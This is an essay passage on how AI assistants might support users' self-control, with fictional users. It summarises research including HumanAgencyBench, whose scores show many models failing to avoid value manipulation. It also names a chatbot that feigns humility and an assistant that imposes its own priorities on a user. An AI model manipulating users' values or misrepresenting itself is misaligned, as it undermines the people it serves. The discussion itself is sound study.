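The best amount of effort therefore depends on how strong her bias is. The assistant doesn't know that at the start, so it would have to begin with a small obstacle and let her adjust it.

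Lukoff and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by letting people switch between two ways of using YouTube. They first surveyed 606 American users and found that 48% were trying to take more control of their viewing or planned to within a month. Only 37% of the goals people described were about watching less. Roughly half were about watching different things, such as more educational videos, and a time limit doesn't help people meet those goals.

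The researchers then built three versions of an app called SwitchTube. Explore opened with recommendations, played the next video automatically and added the word "viral" to every search. Focus opened with a search box and had no autoplay. Switch let people move between the two modes whenever they liked. Forty-six people who wanted to change their viewing used each version for a week and rated their sessions from 1 to 7.

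| Version | Median time in the week | Sense of control | Satisfaction | Fit with personal goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 117 minutes | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Focus | 145 minutes | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Switch | 107 minutes | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

People could leave Focus mode freely, but many still found it useful. They would search for a particular video, watch it, and only then turn on the recommendations. Lukoff and colleagues think this worked because people with good self-control mostly avoid temptations rather than resist them.

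The ratings favour Switch, but while its advantage over Explore was statistically reliable on all three measures, its advantage over Focus was clear only on satisfaction. Everyone used Switch last, so practice with the app may have improved its scores. Explore was also an unusually weak comparison, since its recommendations weren't personal and its searches returned irrelevant results. The researchers didn't record how much people watched on YouTube itself.

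For Ana, the most important result is that Focus didn't reduce viewing time. People watched videos they had chosen, and watched them for longer. This design suits her if she wants to watch better videos in the evenings, but it may not help her be asleep at eleven, because she could still stay up watching a good, long lecture.

### Checks on a distorted judgement

Neither a plan nor a limit would correct Tom's memory. The best-supported check is still for him to list the weaknesses in his own case, although the evidence comes from the mock lawsuit, not from assistants. The assistant should ask him to do this before it drafts anything, because once he has a message he likes, he has another reason to defend it.

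A delay can help when a mistake comes from a passing emotion. If Ana wants to email her supervisor at one in the morning to quit her thesis, an assistant could offer to keep the draft until nine, when her anger will probably have faded. A delay wouldn't help Tom, because his memory of the hospital trips will be just as selective tomorrow. The case for delays rests on evidence that people in the grip of an emotion underestimate its effect on them, not on trials of assistants that hold messages back. Some messages can't wait, so Ana should be able to send hers immediately if she confirms that she wants to.

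Kennedy (2022), in *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support*, proposes software that notices when someone's reasoning has gone wrong and explains how. Her example is a manager who values the welfare of employees but, under pressure, considers only the people who speak up in meetings. She would develop the adviser in stages:

1. Simulate a manager who makes this mistake.
2. Give the simulated manager the ability to compare his reasoning with a written standard and correct it.
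3. Have the corrected version advise another simulated manager who still makes the mistake.
4. Replace that second manager with a human being.

In Kennedy's design, the adviser might explain that it first preferred the same option as the user, then realised it had ignored relevant information. This is a tactful way to criticise someone, and it would be true because the program would have made and corrected that mistake. A chatbot that said this only to sound humble would be lying.

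Kennedy's paper is an untested research plan. Her early versions also assume that the adviser and the person have the same information. That may be enough for the adviser to point out that Tom's message never mentions his sister's complaints, but not to find the two trips he cancelled.

Ana's conflict is between what she wants now and what she wants over the year. In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) suggest that a support system should talk to its user about such conflicts. They argue that a record of past behaviour can't reveal how someone would like to behave in future. In their design, the system points out a mismatch, such as a skipped workout, and discusses what to do about it. If necessary, it then asks about the goals and values behind the plan and updates its picture of the person.

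Thirteen adults in two online focus groups read scripted conversations of this kind and disliked much of what they read. One found it very annoying for the system to say "you set this goal", and another took a suggestion of a "bland diet" as punishment. Questions about values confused people when they came in the middle of a practical conversation. One participant said they would uninstall a system that kept going after being told to stop. Another thought an agreeable script was unhelpful because it didn't help the user be healthier. Participants liked being offered alternatives, such as moving a workout to another day, and having the advice explained.

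Thirteen people's reactions to fictional conversations can't show whether such conversations change anyone's behaviour, but they are useful evidence about wording and timing. At midnight Ana needs a short, practical question, and a discussion of why she wants a degree can wait for the weekend.

### When the assistant does the task

If Ana keeps forgetting to pay her electricity bill, the assistant can pay it for her. This removes the gap between intention and action because she no longer has to act. Agents that can use websites and accounts make this possible for more and more tasks, such as renewing a passport or returning a parcel.

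To decide whether to delegate a task to an assistant, Ana can ask whether she would still get what she wanted if somebody else did it. She wants the electricity to stay on and doesn't care who pays the bill. But she won't get fit from somebody else's workout, or learn Portuguese by having an assistant write her essay. Friendship is less clear. The assistant could send her friend a kind birthday message, and he might be pleased. But part of what he values is that she thought of him, and she didn't if she only learned of the birthday from his reply.

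Even then, the assistant can do the work around the task. It can book the tennis court, sort her notes, or find an evening when she and her friend are both free. It could arrange the call from Ruth's doctor. If it could draft the contracts that keep Owen at the office, he might be able to coach on Thursdays and still become a partner, and no one would have to decide which of those wishes is the real one.

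Delegation also has drawbacks. When Ana paid her bills herself, she would notice if one had doubled or if she no longer used a subscription. An agent that pays everything on time can waste her money for years. It should tell her about unusual amounts and occasionally ask whether she still wants each regular payment. When she is trying to learn something, it should leave the difficult part to her.

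### A rule for Ana

Delegation can't help with Ana's bedtime, which needs some combination of a plan and a limit. In one possible version, which nobody has tested as a whole, she sets up both on a Sunday afternoon.

1. The rule: on nights before a working day, conversations end at eleven. Ana chooses the time and writes down in her own words what the rule is for.
2. The trigger: the clock in the place where she is. The assistant mentions the time at a quarter to eleven and stops at eleven. The rule doesn't apply to emergencies or urgent practical questions.
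3. What the assistant says: "It's eleven, so I'll stop here. I've saved our place." It doesn't mention her supervisor, her record or her character, and it doesn't pretend that anything is broken.
4. The override: she writes one sentence about why tonight is an exception, chooses a new stopping time and waits two minutes. The assistant then carries on without arguing. It doesn't judge whether her reason is good enough.
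5. The delay: she can ask to loosen or delete the rule at any time, but the change takes effect at noon the next day, after she has confirmed it. She needs no one else's permission.
6. The review: once a month, on a weekend afternoon, the assistant shows her how often she kept the rule and what reasons she gave for exceptions. The rule then expires unless she renews it.

The override and the delay serve different purposes. The override allows for nights that Ana couldn't foresee, and its slight inconvenience discourages her from using it every time. The assistant also learns more from her sentence than it would from another late night, much as small, effortful signals help users steer a recommendation system.

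The delay is meant to distinguish a lapse from a change of mind. Suppose Ana values a chat at 6 and the next day's tiredness at −10, but gives half weight to anything that happens tomorrow or later. At midnight she would delete the rule for tonight, because 6 − 5 = +1. If the deletion only applied from tomorrow, she would halve both values, get 3 − 5 = −2, and leave the rule alone. If the tiredness were only −4, she would get 3 − 2 = +1 and delete the rule, as she should. A two-minute delay probably wouldn't have this effect, because two minutes from now still feels like now.

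Because she asked for the refusal in advance and can withdraw the request, the assistant isn't imposing its own idea of a good bedtime. But the rule covers only its conversations, not her videos, so she should also make the if-then plan to leave her phone in the kitchen.

### If eleven o'clock was never her idea

Suppose Ana chose eleven as her bedtime because her mother goes to bed then and an article said that successful people do too. She sleeps well from one until nine, has no morning classes, and does her best thinking in late conversations about her thesis, but she believes staying up late is a bad habit.

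The rule now works as designed, but it harms her. She goes to bed at eleven and lies awake. She seldom uses the override, because asking for an exception feels like admitting a weakness. At the monthly review the assistant congratulates her on keeping the rule on 19 nights out of 20, and she renews it. She writes less, and blames herself for that as well. The delay makes things worse, because each noon she reconsiders the rule with the article in mind and leaves it in place.

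In a better review, the assistant would look for signs of this. It could ask which late nights she was glad about, and whether she would keep the rule if nobody knew when she went to bed. If her exceptions are mostly for work she is proud of, or she wrote more before the rule began, it should tell her so and suggest trying a later bedtime for a month. It shouldn't tell her that her real self prefers one o'clock, since she may have other reasons for wanting an early night.

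Ana can recover from a bad month, but if Owen set a similar rule to keep his Thursdays free for work, the club might find another coach before his first review. When a rule requires someone to give up something hard to get back, a good assistant would ask these questions before enforcing it and suggest a trial that keeps the old arrangement open.

### Testing assistants on simulated people

Developers can check some of an assistant's habits before anyone relies on it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in the world. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 after filtering for quality and variety. Another language model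 scored each reply out of 10, deducting points for specified faults, such as giving a complete answer to a student who had asked only for guidance.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something the model needs to know | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
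| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Models varied widely around these averages. Several of the newest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Companies have since released newer models, so the scores are a better guide to how much this behaviour varies than to how any current product behaves.

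The scoring was fairly consistent. The judging model agreed with the average of several human raters more than individual raters agreed with one another. But the raters disagreed a good deal. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat the raters as the final authority, and they warn developers not to use the scores as targets.

The scores depend on what the researchers count as support. In the value manipulation test, the imaginary users care about things like palindromes, and a model loses points for steering them toward conventional benefits. This is a sensible way to detect a model that imposes its own priorities, but it is little help in judging how a model would treat Owen, whose stated value is entirely conventional and may not be his own. A model that accepted his ambition without comment would respect what he said but might still fail him.

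Each test also consists of one message and one reply. A simulated Ana can ask to keep chatting, and a judge can check whether the assistant asks if tonight is an exception. But the simulated Ana has no previous nights and no next morning, so the test can't show whether a real user would get tired of the question after three weeks, learn to type "exception" without thinking, or switch to another chatbot. Longer simulations could include some of this, but they would reproduce their designers' beliefs about how people respond to reminders. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend trials with real people to find out what effects the behaviours have.

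### Finding out whether it helped

To test Ana's rule, researchers could randomly assign people who want an earlier bedtime to either the rule or a plain reminder. They should then measure what participants do, what they later think of the rule, and how they manage without it.

To measure behaviour, the researchers should ask people when they go to sleep and, with their permission, also record it. Self-reports can be misleading, as the difference between objective and self-reported effects in the planning studies shows. Recording only when conversations end would be worse, because everyone who switched to videos instead of going to sleep would count as a success.

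To measure later endorsement, researchers can ask people after some months whether they are glad they had the rule. The answers are more informative if researchers ask at different times of day and include people who deleted the rule. Endorsement can still mislead, since the version of Ana with the borrowed bedtime would approve from the start. If people sleep more and say they are glad, but their work and friendships suffer, researchers should look more closely before calling the rule a success.

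Switching the rule off for a month could test whether Ana still needs the tool. Suppose she used to fall asleep at 12:50 a.m. and now does so at 11:20 p.m. If she drifts only to 11:40 p.m. without the rule, she has probably formed a habit. If she goes straight back to 12:50 a.m., she was relying on the tool. Lasting change is at least possible, because people whom Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid for a few weeks to use social media less kept using it less after the payments ended.

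Going back to ten to one wouldn't prove that the rule had failed, since people depend on alarm clocks for decades without regretting it. Dependence is more worrying if Ana can no longer decide on a bedtime without asking, or if she stays with a worse assistant because it is the only one that has her rule. She should be able to take the rule with her if she switches, and it is short enough to write on a card.
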